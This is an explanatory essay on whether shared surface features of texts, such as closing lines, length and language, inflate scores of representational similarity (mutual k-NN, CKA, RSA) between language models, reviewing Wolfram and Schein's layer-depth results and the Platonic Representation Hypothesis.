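# Do Shared Surface Features of Texts Explain Why Language Models' Activations Look Alike?

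## How models are compared through their activations

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, gave the same 2,048 web texts to two language models that Meta and Google had trained separately. Of the 10 texts whose activations were closest to those of an article on ice climbing, 7 were the same in both models. These texts had almost nothing to do with ice climbing or with one another, but many ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter.

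Comparing models through their activations is part of the study of representational similarity, in which researchers measure how alike two systems are internally, regardless of their outputs. The method came to machine learning from neuroscience. Its results depend on the comparison set, which is the collection of texts that the researcher runs through both models. Web texts share many features besides subject matter, including closing lines, page templates, language, and length. These shared features may explain some of the agreement between models.

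### From a text to a vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B and 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. Each layer rewrites every token's list, using information from other tokens. A token's activation at a given layer is its list at the end of that layer. The activation is a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, so one can treat it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

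In most language models, a token's activation depends on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Engineers call this causal attention.

A text of 800 tokens leaves 800 vectors at each layer, and a comparison between texts needs one vector per text. *PoolBench* (2026) covers 19 ways of getting from many to one, of which two matter here. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and the text has $n$ tokens, then

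- last-token reading takes $h_n$ and drops the rest;
- mean pooling takes the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$.

*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) repeats the usual argument for last-token reading, which is that under causal attention only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, while an average includes activations that reflect only its beginning. However, *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which the last-token vector depended heavily on the tokens near the end of the text.

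A theorem in *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the asymmetry fairly precise by bounding how far a small change to input token $i$ can move the final vector. The bound uses a table $A$, where $A_{j,i}$ represents how much token $i$ contributes to position $j$ across all the layers. Each row sums to 1, and $A_{j,i}$ is zero whenever token $i$ comes after position $j$. The bound is $K A_{n,i}$ for last-token reading and $\frac{K}{n}\sum_j A_{j,i}$ for mean pooling, where $K$ is a constant that depends on the model's depth.

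Suppose an 800-token text ends with an 8-token line. Under last-token reading, the theorem allows those 8 tokens to take up nearly all of the last row, and therefore nearly all of $K$. Under mean pooling, only the last 8 positions can draw on them, so the tokens' ceilings add up to at most 8/800 of $K$, or 1%. These limits don't measure actual sensitivity, but retrieval tests by Ding and colleagues are consistent with them. On SciFact, where the task is to find the research paper relevant to a scientific claim, Mistral-7B without further training scored 42.1 out of 100 with mean pooling and 0.35 with last-token reading.

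Mean pooling preserves surface properties that run through a whole text, such as its language and format. It also isn't always better than using a single token's activations. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared a language model's activations for captions with a vision model's activations for the matching pictures. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than using the best single tokens near its end.

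Published comparisons differ in which tokens' activations they use, which makes their results harder to compare. Wolfram and Schein used the last token. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper at the centre of the current debate, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) averaged over tokens. They reported no strong sign of agreement between language and vision models when they used the last token alone.

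### Scoring the agreement

Inside one model, the standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The $k$ nearest neighbours of a text are the $k$ other texts in the comparison set with the highest cosine similarity to it.

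Activations from two different models can't be compared number by number. The seventeenth number in one model's vectors doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in the other's, and the vectors often differ in length. Even two sets of activations that are rotations or mirror images of each other would look different by this method, but Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that one may well want to count them as equivalent. So researchers work out which texts are close to which within each model, and then compare the results. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University calls this measuring "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

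The mutual k-NN score does it with neighbour lists. Let $S_1(i)$ be the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of text $i$ in one model and $S_2(i)$ the set in the other. For $N$ texts,

$$m_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_1(i)\cap S_2(i)|}{k}$$

which is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common, from 0 to 1.

Here is the calculation for five invented texts and two invented models, P and Q, with $k=2$. The vectors have only two dimensions so that the calculation can be done by hand. A single angle therefore gives each vector's direction, and a smaller difference between two angles means a higher cosine similarity. Only texts 1, 2 and 3 end with "Follow us on Twitter".

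| Text | Angle in P | Angle in Q | Nearest two in P | Nearest two in Q | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Football match report | 0° | 210° | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2. Bread recipe | 10° | 230° | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3. Court report | 25° | 200° | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4. Football transfer news | 90° | 300° | 3, 5 | 2, 5 | 1 |
| 5. Cake recipe | 110° | 320° | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 1 |

The lists share 8 entries out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.8. The large differences between the angles in P and those in Q don't affect it. With so few texts, chance gives a score of 0.5, because two texts picked at random from four candidates match half of any list on average. With 2,048 texts and $k=10$, chance gives about 0.005.

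Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, uses every pair of texts instead of the nearest ones. For each model one fills an $N\times N$ table with the dot products between all pairs of activations, then centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero. Call the centred tables $K$ and $L$. Then

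$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is cosine similarity again, with each whole table treated as one long vector. The score runs from 0 to 1. It remains one of the most widely used measures, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is older. Neuroscientists introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to get around a problem much like the one above, that nobody knows which brain cell in one animal corresponds to which in another, or to which unit of a computer model. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, give the recipe in three steps: record the pattern of activity for each stimulus, tabulate the distance between every two patterns, and correlate the tables from the two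 systems. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ list the $N(N-1)/2$ distances in each table,

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}(d_1,d_2)$$

where the correlation is often a rank correlation, so that only the order of the distances counts. Five texts give 10 distances and 2,048 texts give about 2.1 million.

Huh and colleagues first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict because it also requires models to match on exactly how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, so they switched to mutual k-NN. They also built a hybrid metric that counts only pairs of near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood.

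The choice of score probably also determines which surface properties can distort the result. Kornblith and colleagues note that distances between activations depend mainly on the few directions in which the activations vary most. A property that splits the whole comparison set in two, such as language in a half-English, half-German collection, could therefore account for much of a CKA or RSA score. A property shared by only a few texts would barely affect those scores, but it can determine those texts' neighbour lists. For example, eleven texts with the same closing line are enough to fill one another's lists of ten. If all eleven lists matched perfectly between two models, they would still contribute only 11/2,048, about 0.005, to the average, so one text's odd neighbours are little evidence about the overall score.

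Each of these scores compares one pair of layers. An affinity matrix collects the scores for every layer of one model against every layer of another; for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B that makes 80 × 32, or 2,560 scores. Huh and colleagues computed such pairwise scores and kept the highest. Wolfram and Schein looked instead at the pattern of scores, particularly whether the high ones run from corner to corner of the matrix. This diagonal structure means that layers at the same relative depth, say a third of the way up, are the most similar. It is harder to produce than a high score, because a surface property that shaped every layer of both models equally would raise all the scores and leave no diagonal.

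### What counts as a surface property

A surface property is a feature of a text that one can identify without understanding the text, such as its last characters, length, language, format, or source website. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), an earlier study of what sentence vectors contain, includes a group of "surface" tests that anyone could pass by looking at the tokens, with no knowledge of linguistics. In one test, a classifier uses a sentence's vector to predict which of six ranges the sentence's length falls into.

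In the same set of tests, sentence length is the target of one test and a confound in another, which is about the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so the sampling procedure breaks the link between length and depth. This prevents a classifier from succeeding by measuring length.

Calling a property of a text "surface" means that it is irrelevant to a particular inference, here usually the inference that two models organise the content of texts in the same way. The same property can matter for another purpose. The language of a text is a distraction when testing whether a model places a German novel near its English translation, but it is essential when sorting documents for translators. Similarly, a closing "Follow us on Twitter" is uninformative about the article above it, but for predicting the next token it is nearly the most useful part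 of the text, because it greatly limits what can follow.

### Dominance and inflation

Two claims about surface properties are easy to confuse. The first is that a property *dominates* a single model's geometry, meaning that texts lie close together mainly because they share the property. The second is that a property *inflates* the measured similarity between two models, meaning that the score is higher than it would be if the property were absent or held constant.

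A surface feature can dominate one model's activations without inflating that model's similarity to another. In model P above, the closing line dominates, since the three texts that have it are one another's nearest neighbours even though they deal with football, bread and a court case. Model R arranges the same texts by topic, with the football pieces (texts 1 and 4) at 0° and 10°, the court report (text 3) at 45°, and the recipes (texts 2 and 5) at 100° and 115°. For texts 1 to 5 in order, the nearest two in R are 3 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 4, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Each of these lists shares exactly one entry with the same text's list in P, so the score is 5/10, which is chance, and the closing line has not made P look like R.

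A property can dominate both models without inflating their similarity score. P and Q score 0.8, and the closing line dominates each. Suppose the closing line were deleted from the texts. If both models then arranged the texts by topic exactly as R does, the score would rise to 1, which would mean the closing line had been lowering the measured agreement. If the score instead fell to 0.5, the closing line would have accounted for all the agreement above chance. The original neighbour lists are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires an intervention on the texts or the activations, or a statistical control.

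A shared surface feature can make two models look more alike even if it doesn't dominate either model's activations. Text length, for example, might have only a small effect in both models but still decide, in both, which of several almost equally close texts comes tenth on a list of nearest neighbors.

Wolfram and Schein also argue against dismissing agreement on surface properties as trivial. Even if a superficial feature explains a set of shared neighbours, we still need to explain why models that different companies trained separately ended up with the same feature, especially when other layers of those models favour different ones. I think this is right in the limited sense that such agreement is a real fact about the models.

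A high score does not imply that the models organise what the texts are about in the same way, though people usually want to draw that conclusion from it.

### What is at stake

The best-known conclusion of that sort is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks, whatever their training objective, data or modality (text, images and so on), "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, texts and images are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the world that casts them. The hypothesis also holds that representations become more alike as models get larger and more capable and as their data and tasks get more varied.

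Huh and colleagues' main evidence across modalities comes from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models processed the captions, and vision models processed the pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists matched those of the vision models. The highest mutual k-NN score, which measures this match, was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

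Surface properties matter here because a shared quirk of the data can look like a shared understanding of the world. According to Quanta Magazine's account of the hypothesis, stronger models trained on the same dataset might agree only because they are all better at picking up its quirks, so agreement across different datasets, or across text and images, is stronger evidence. But the dataset used to compare the models can also have quirks, and every model in the study sees that dataset. Wolfram made the same complaint to the magazine, saying that a result from one dataset may not carry over to a more unusual one.

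*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a stronger version of the hypothesis, which holds that one can translate between two models' activations from their geometry alone, without paired examples, and tests it on brain recordings.

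Working out what a model's activations represent is slow, so interpretability researchers hope that findings in one model will hold in others. Some evidence that they might does not rely on neighbour lists. Huh and colleagues review experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one vision model to the upper layers of another through a simple learned connection, and the combined network still performed well. Shared closing lines could not explain that result, but much of the evidence for language models consists of similarity scores on web text, where they could produce at least some of the agreement. If two models match only because of closing lines, the match would be of little use for transferring findings about anything else.

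## Observation of web text: shared endings in 24 language models

The ice-climbing article is one of 2,048 texts that Wolfram and Schein drew at random from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, mostly news articles. They ran all the texts through 24 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nine come from Meta, six from Google, and three each from Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. For every layer, the researchers took the activation at each text's last token and found the text's ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. They then computed mutual k-NN scores between the layers of each pair of models, which gives 276 affinity matrices, one per pair.

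Some of the models are related. Eight were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow users' requests, and the sample also includes the base models of at least four of these. This can't explain the main result, because the result holds in all 276 pairs, and 216 of them consist of models from different companies.

### The ice-climbing text

The article opens with the words "Training For Ice and Mixed Climbing Series". At layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, its three nearest neighbours are a piece about Democrats' reactions to Donald Trump, a report on a Swedish prosecution, and a quiz about the television programme *The Great British Bake Off*. The same three are nearest at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Four more texts appear in both models' lists of ten nearest neighbours: a story about Air Force cadets in need of medical care, one about a Republican candidate for Congress,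 one about the richest person in Venezuela, and a page that opens with JavaScript code from the advertising company Taboola.

Many of these texts share the Twitter ending, and Wolfram and Schein suggest that mentions of Twitter could dominate the activations at both layers. They don't report how many of the 2,048 texts end this way. If only a dozen did, the ending alone would be enough to fill both lists with nearly the same texts. If a hundred did, two lists of ten drawn at random from them would share about one text. Seven shared neighbours would then mean that both models' activations also reflect something finer, such as the exact wording of the closing line.

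The researchers next compared layers near the top of both models, layer 30 of 32 in Llama and layer 40 of 42 in Gemma. The two layers share six of ten neighbours: texts about Trump and Hillary Clinton, the Queen's use of new technology, a Manchester City signing, an event at the El Paso Museum of Art, Mitt Romney, and selfies. Wolfram and Schein found no surface feature that links these texts, but they say one may exist. None of Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 was among its ten at layer 10.

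They use that last fact to argue against the trivial explanation. If one obvious feature of the article, such as a mention of Twitter, determined its neighbours throughout the model, it would do so at both layer 10 and layer 30, but it doesn't.

This counts against a single feature explaining the similarity. It also gives little support to the idea that the upper layers agree about content, since a football signing is hardly closer in subject to ice climbing than a baking quiz is. A common ending is hard to check for because the activations come from the last token of each text, and the published lists show only the first few words.

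Gemma's two lists also overlap more than Llama's. The Taboola page and an announcement from the company UrtheCast about the launch of two cameras are both among Gemma's ten neighbours at layers 20 and 40. Two random lists of ten from 2,047 texts would share two or more entries only about once in a thousand tries. However, some overlap is unsurprising, because each layer adds to the output of the one below and so layers of one model are never independent. The Taboola page is also in Llama's layer-10 list.

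One possible explanation is that these two texts are close to a great many others, whatever their content. Such points, called hubs, are common in spaces with many dimensions. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs among 50,000 snippets of 20 words, using the last token's activation at the last layer. They listed each snippet's ten nearest neighbours, so a snippet appears in ten lists on average, and they called it a hub if it appeared in at least 100. With a distance that ranks neighbours exactly as cosine similarity does, Mistral-7B had 201 hubs in one collection, and the largest appeared in 596 lists. Llama-3-8B had 34, and its largest appeared in 164. In the examples Nielsen and colleagues read, the hubs were mostly near snippets with unrelated meanings.

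If two models have the same hubs, their neighbour lists will overlap even for texts unrelated to the hubs. This would be another source of agreement without shared content, separate from the Twitter endings. The only evidence for it here is two texts in the lists of one article, and those texts may share some feature with that article in particular. Wolfram and Schein don't report how many of the 2,048 lists contain each text, which would show whether these two are hubs.

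### Agreement by depth

One article can't establish a pattern, so the study's main evidence is the affinity matrices. Wolfram and Schein calculate that the chance score is about 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, and that the probability of reaching 0.4 by chance is around $10^{-143{,}449}$.

That number is less informative than it looks, because the calculation assumes that every set of ten texts is equally likely to be a text's neighbour list. Any grouping of the texts, whether by topic or by closing line, breaks that assumption.

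The diagonal structure is the more informative result, and it appears even between models with very different numbers of layers. Between Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32, the early layers match almost one to one. Many middle layers of the larger model correspond to a few in the smaller one, and the late layers all resemble one another. A layer's best match is about equally good at every depth. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since one might expect more agreement in the first and last layers, where the activations are closest to the input and output.

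To test for the diagonal, they compared the average score near it with the average elsewhere. For models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n \ge m$, a cell that compares layer $i$ of the deeper model with layer $j$ of the shallower one counts as near the diagonal if

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

If the models have the same number of layers, this is the ordinary diagonal. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, it is a band 11 cells wide that covers 26% of the matrix. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, the band is 49 cells wide and covers 61%.

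So the test shows only that scores are lower towards the two corners where early layers of one model meet late layers of the other. This is a fairly loose result, especially for models of very different depths. In the ice-climbing example, the band extends as far as the pair of Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20, which are 31% and 48% of the way up their models, and the pair of layers 30 and 40. Wolfram and Schein provide better evidence for matching by relative depth. They trace each layer's best match in the other model and find that this path stays close to proportional in all the pairs of models they examined.

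A t-test on the cells inside and outside the band gives p-values of 0.0004 or less for every pair of models. But a t-test treats each cell as a separate observation, and adjacent cells are far from separate, because adjacent layers of a model have similar activations. The researchers therefore also used a block bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Cut the affinity matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells.
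2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and assemble them into a new matrix of the same size. This keeps the resemblance between adjacent cells but scrambles any larger pattern.
3. Compute the gap between the average inside the band and the average outside it.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the scrambled gap is at least as large as the real one. That fraction is the p-value.

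For most pairs of models, no scrambled matrix had a gap as large as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks. Because the claim is that *every* pair has a diagonal, the largest p-value is the relevant one, and no correction for multiple tests is needed.

The bootstrap reshuffles blocks of layers while the texts stay fixed, however, so it can't show which properties of the texts produce the pattern.

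### Random strings, film reviews and translated books

The similarity between two models' activations can depend on the texts they are given. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its own instruction-tuned version. On web text, the two models' activations were similar at corresponding layers throughout the network. On IFEval, a set of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, the similarity was much lower in the late layers.

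The researchers also generated 2,048 strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. The same strings still tended to be close together in different models, and here the researchers could identify the reason. Early and late layers group the strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" has other strings ending in "Uc" as its neighbours. Middle layers don't group them this way, and their groupings have little in common between models.

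Too few strings share their last two characters to fill these lists. If the strings use the 94 printable characters on a standard keyboard, only about one in five has the same last two characters as any other string, but each shares its last character with about 22 others. Two models that each picked ten of the same 22 at random would agree on nearly half. Because the strings have no subject matter, this is the study's clearest case of a surface property inflating the similarity between models, rather than just dominating the geometry inside each.

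The diagonal disappears with these strings. One model's early layers are about as similar to another model's late layers as to its early ones, since early and late layers both respond to the same final characters. This supports the argument from depth, because the matrix lacks a diagonal when one surface feature drives the similarity, whereas the web-text matrices have one.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that middle layers may be less sensitive to superficial features. The ice-climbing example counts against a broad version of that idea, since the Twitter endings turned up about a third of the way up one model and halfway up the other. The experiment used random strings, which contain no phrases, so it could not detect a layer that responds to closing phrases but ignores single characters. It shows only that middle layers respond little to final characters.

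Film reviews from IMDB and the opening paragraphs of featured Wikipedia articles come closer to a natural control, because they are ordinary prose without the closing lines of a news site. Wolfram and Schein report that the diagonal is generally present for the film reviews, so invitations to follow somebody on Twitter can't be its only source. They print the matrices for the Wikipedia paragraphs but don't discuss them, and they ran the block bootstrap only on web text.

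These controls remove one kind of ending but leave other surface properties in place. A film review may end with a score out of ten, and the texts in both collections vary in length. The researchers also do not report average scores that would show how much agreement falls without the website endings. Even if they did, a fall would be hard to interpret, because film reviews also cover a much narrower range of subjects than news articles.

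In another experiment, one model received passages from books in English and the other the same passages in German. Agreement was lower than when both models received the same language, and the diagonal was weak, with the most similarity between middle layers. Translation replaces nearly all the words, so this is some evidence of agreement on content, although passages keep their relative length, names and much of their punctuation. The weak diagonal may also understate what the models share, since *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) finds that language-specific information carried up from earlier layers partly hides the common structure.

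### What the argument from depth rules out

A single surface feature that affected every layer in the same way would not produce a diagonal, but different surface features at successive depths could, if they came in the same order in every model.

An invented example shows this. It has 121 texts, one for each combination of 11 closing lines and 11 lengths, and two models, X with four layers and Y with six. In the lower half of each model, a text's ten nearest neighbours are the other texts with the same closing line. In the upper half, they are the other texts of the same length. Any two lower-half layers therefore score 1 against each other, and so do any two upper-half layers. A lower-half layer scores 0 against an upper-half layer, because no two texts share both a closing line and a length.

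With the band defined as above, the average score is 0.83 inside it and 0.17 outside. Within each model, a text's lower and upper lists share no members, as with Llama's two lists for the ice-climbing article. The invented models therefore reproduce both the diagonal and the disjoint lists, although nothing in them depends on what a text is about.

Parts of such a series appear in the real results, but the part for late layers is missing. Early layers group random strings by their final characters, and layers further up seem to group some web texts by a closing phrase. On random strings, late layers group by final characters again, so they resemble early layers. On web text, however, early and late layers of different models agree much less than layers at similar depths do, so something besides final characters must separate late layers from early ones. It could be content or the kind of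 word likely to follow the text, and the study can't distinguish these.

In either case, a shared superficial focus would itself need explaining. But a shared series of surface features would be a regularity in how models process the ends of texts, which would not be enough to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

A direct test would be to delete the closing lines from the same 2,048 texts and compute the matrices again, which Wolfram and Schein did not do. Their other inputs are entirely different collections, so subject, style and length change along with the endings. Repeating the web-text comparison with mean pooling would also be useful, because it would keep the same texts but reduce the influence of their last few tokens.

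### Later studies

*Contravariance Theory* (2026), a theoretical paper by other researchers on why networks that solve hard tasks should come to resemble one another, cites the diagonal as especially supportive of the view that layers match in order of depth. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) also supports this view, using a different method. It fits a correspondence between all the layers of two language models at once and scores it by how well one model's activations predict the other's. Early layers again match early layers, and late layers match late ones. The pattern is noisier when the method matches each pair of layers separately.

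In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested agreement between models on inputs without website endings, using mean pooling instead of last-token reading. They wrote 200 short inputs in ten categories, and later a second set of 200, and compared five models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. When computer code and foreign languages were excluded, an average of 32% of inputs in the first set and 41% in the second had the same nearest neighbour in two models' final layers, compared with 0.6% expected by chance.

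Boilerplate can't explain that agreement, but other surface features might explain part of it. The categories include questions, unfinished sentences and deliberate repetition, which differ in format as well as in meaning. Gabriel and colleagues checked the length of the inputs and the rarity of their words. Both correlated only weakly with the distances between activations, below 0.10 in four of the models and at most 0.18 in the fifth.

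Gabriel and colleagues' results by depth differ from those on OpenWebText. The correlation between two models' distances was 0.90 to 0.93 before the first layer, which they attribute to words that the inputs share. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers and rose to about 0.65 at the top. They conclude that pairing off individual middle layers is not meaningful, whereas Wolfram and Schein found middle layers as similar as any others. The studies differ in score, pooling, texts and model size, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

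In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models on two large web collections, DCLM and FineWeb, again with mean pooling. The models' distances correlated at about 0.53 across all pairs of texts. The correlation was about 0.10 when they kept only pairs in which one text was among the other's nearest 0.5% in at least one of the models. In a sample of 2,048 texts, 0.5% is about ten neighbours, the number Wolfram and Schein used.

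This suggests that agreement about close neighbours on web text is fragile once the last token no longer represents the whole text. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two scores measure different things. Mutual k-NN measures whether the same texts appear on both models' lists of nearest neighbours, while Wu and Khosla test whether the models rank the close pairs in the same order of distance. Their selection of pairs also lowers the correlation somewhat, since a pair that is far apart in one model is included only if it is close in the other. Their main analysis uses only the second-to-last layer of each model, so it doesn't test the diagonal.

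## Theory: how a surface feature comes to dominate distances, and why models would share it

A closing line can raise the measured similarity between two models only if it contributes enough to each model's activations to affect the distances, and affects them in the same way in both models. The first condition is geometric, and a fairly small surface component can meet it. The second depends on what the models' training has in common.

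### What a shared ending adds to the dot product

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, write the vector for a text as a sum of parts. They worked with embedding models, which developers train specifically to turn whole texts into vectors, but the algebra applies to any activation. In a simplified version, the activation of text $i$ is

$$x_i = c_i + s_i + e_i$$

where $c_i$ reflects the content, $s_i$ the surface properties and $e_i$ is noise. Fan and colleagues divide the surface part further, into properties that the researcher has on record, such as source or language, and properties that nobody has recorded. The dot product of two activations is then

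$$x_i\cdot x_j = \underbrace{c_i\cdot c_j}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{s_i\cdot s_j}_{\text{surface}} + \underbrace{c_i\cdot s_j + s_i\cdot c_j}_{\text{mixed}} + \text{noise terms}$$

Only the first term measures whether the texts are about similar things. If the parts are uncorrelated and average zero, the mixed terms and the noise terms cancel out over many pairs. The surface term doesn't cancel for texts with the same surface part $s$, because it equals $\lVert s\rVert^2$, which is always positive. It therefore adds the same amount for every pair of pages with the same closing line, whatever their subjects.

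In real collections the parts are often correlated, for example when a closing line appears only on one newspaper's sports pages. The mixed terms then don't cancel, and the surface part carries some information about the topic.

Even a small bonus can decide a text's neighbours. Suppose every content part has a squared length of 1 and every surface part has a squared length of 0.3, which is 23% of the total of 1.3. Suppose also that the surface parts for different endings are at right angles to each other and to the content parts. Two texts with the same ending and unrelated content then have a cosine similarity of 0.3/1.3, or 0.23. Two texts with different endings, whose content parts have a cosine similarity of 0.25, reach only 0.25/1.3, or 0.19.

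In a random sample of web pages, few texts have a close match in content, so a shared ending mostly has to outweigh chance resemblances. If the content spreads evenly over 100 directions, the dot products of unrelated content parts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tenth-highest of 2,047 such values is about 0.26. Suppose 50 of the pages share a closing line that adds 0.3 to the dot product between any two of them. For any one of these pages, the ten best of the other 49 score above roughly 0.38, and almost no page outside the group scores that high by chance. Pages with the same closing line therefore fill nearly the whole neighbour list, although more than three quarters of each activation is content.

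### Why CKA gives large components so much weight

Principal components are the directions in which a set of activations varies, in order of how much variance each explains. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, use them to write linear CKA, the version defined earlier, as

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

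Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance that component $i$ explains in the first model, and $u_i$ lists the texts' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. Likewise, $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ describe component $j$ in the second model. The squared dot product $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ is 1 if the two components arrange the texts identically and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

A component that both models share, with variance $\lambda$ in each, adds $\lambda^2$ to the numerator, so a shared component with 30 times the variance of another adds 900 times as much. When one component explains nearly all the variance in each model, CKA is approximately $\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2$, which compares only the largest component of each model.

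Take two invented models that share one surface direction with a variance of 30. Each also has 100 content directions with a variance of 1, and the content directions of one model have nothing to do with those of the other. The surface explains 30/130, or 23%, of the variance in each model. With many texts,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{30\times 30}{30^2+100\times 1^2}=\frac{900}{1000}=0.90$$

A surface direction with a variance of 10, only 9% of the total, would still give 100/200, or 0.5.

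If the surface property splits the texts into two equal halves, then in both models it adds 30 to the dot product of two texts from the same half and subtracts 30 from the dot product of two texts from different halves. The content adds or subtracts a random amount, typically around 10, that is unrelated between the models. Most of the variation in the dot products therefore comes from the surface property and is the same in both models, so an RSA score computed from them would also be about 0.90.

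The condition "with many texts" is needed because unrelated directions don't give a CKA of exactly zero in a finite sample. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives that the chance level grows with the ratio of dimensions to texts. With 2,048 texts, the chance level for the 100 content directions alone would be about 0.05, too small to change the example. The chance level of mutual k-NN doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

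*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) accordingly uses linear CKA only to describe global geometry, such as how the activations form clusters. It warns, citing two earlier studies, that in high dimensions one can change the score without changing a model's behavior much.

### Why neighbour lists react differently

The same two models barely agree by mutual k-NN. With 2,048 texts in two equal halves, all ten of a text's nearest neighbours come from its own half in both models. Which ten of the 1,023 candidates they are depends on content, which the two models represent in unrelated ways. The two lists therefore share 10/1,023 of their entries on average, giving a score of about 0.01, which is twice the chance level but far below the CKA of 0.90.

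Small groups have the opposite effect. Suppose the surface part keeps its total variance of 30 but now consists of 186 different closing lines, each on 11 texts and each with its own direction. No single direction has a variance much above 0.16, and because CKA squares the variances, these small ones count for even less. CKA is about 0.11, barely more than the 0.07 that two unrelated models of this kind would get with so few texts. Mutual k-NN rises to about 0.3, because each text shares its ending with ten others, and between five and six of those are among its nearest neighbors in each model.

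Broad divisions among the texts being compared can inflate CKA, while many small groups of texts with nearly identical endings can inflate mutual k-NN, the score that Wolfram and Schein used.

### When a surface part lowers the score

The models in these examples share only the surface feature. Suppose instead that two models share all 100 directions of content, but each has its own surface direction with a variance of 30, unrelated to the other's. The same formula now gives a CKA of 100/1000, or 0.10. Someone who relied on these scores alone would conclude that two models with identical content are nearly unrelated, and that two models that share only a surface feature are nearly the same.

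Mutual k-NN does better here. A text's neighbours come from a different half of the collection in each model, but the two halves share about 50% of their texts and the order within the overlap is the same, so about half of each neighbour list matches.

| What the two invented models share | CKA | Mutual k-NN, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| One property that splits the texts in half | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 186 closing lines, each on 11 texts | 0.1 | 0.3 |
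| All the content, but not the property that splits the texts | 0.1 | 0.5 |

*Contravariance Theory* reaches a similar conclusion about RSA for networks in general. It divides a network's table of similarities into a core, which the task determines, and a remainder, which does not affect what the network computes. The remainder can completely dominate the raw RSA score, so two networks that compute exactly the same thing can look arbitrarily different.

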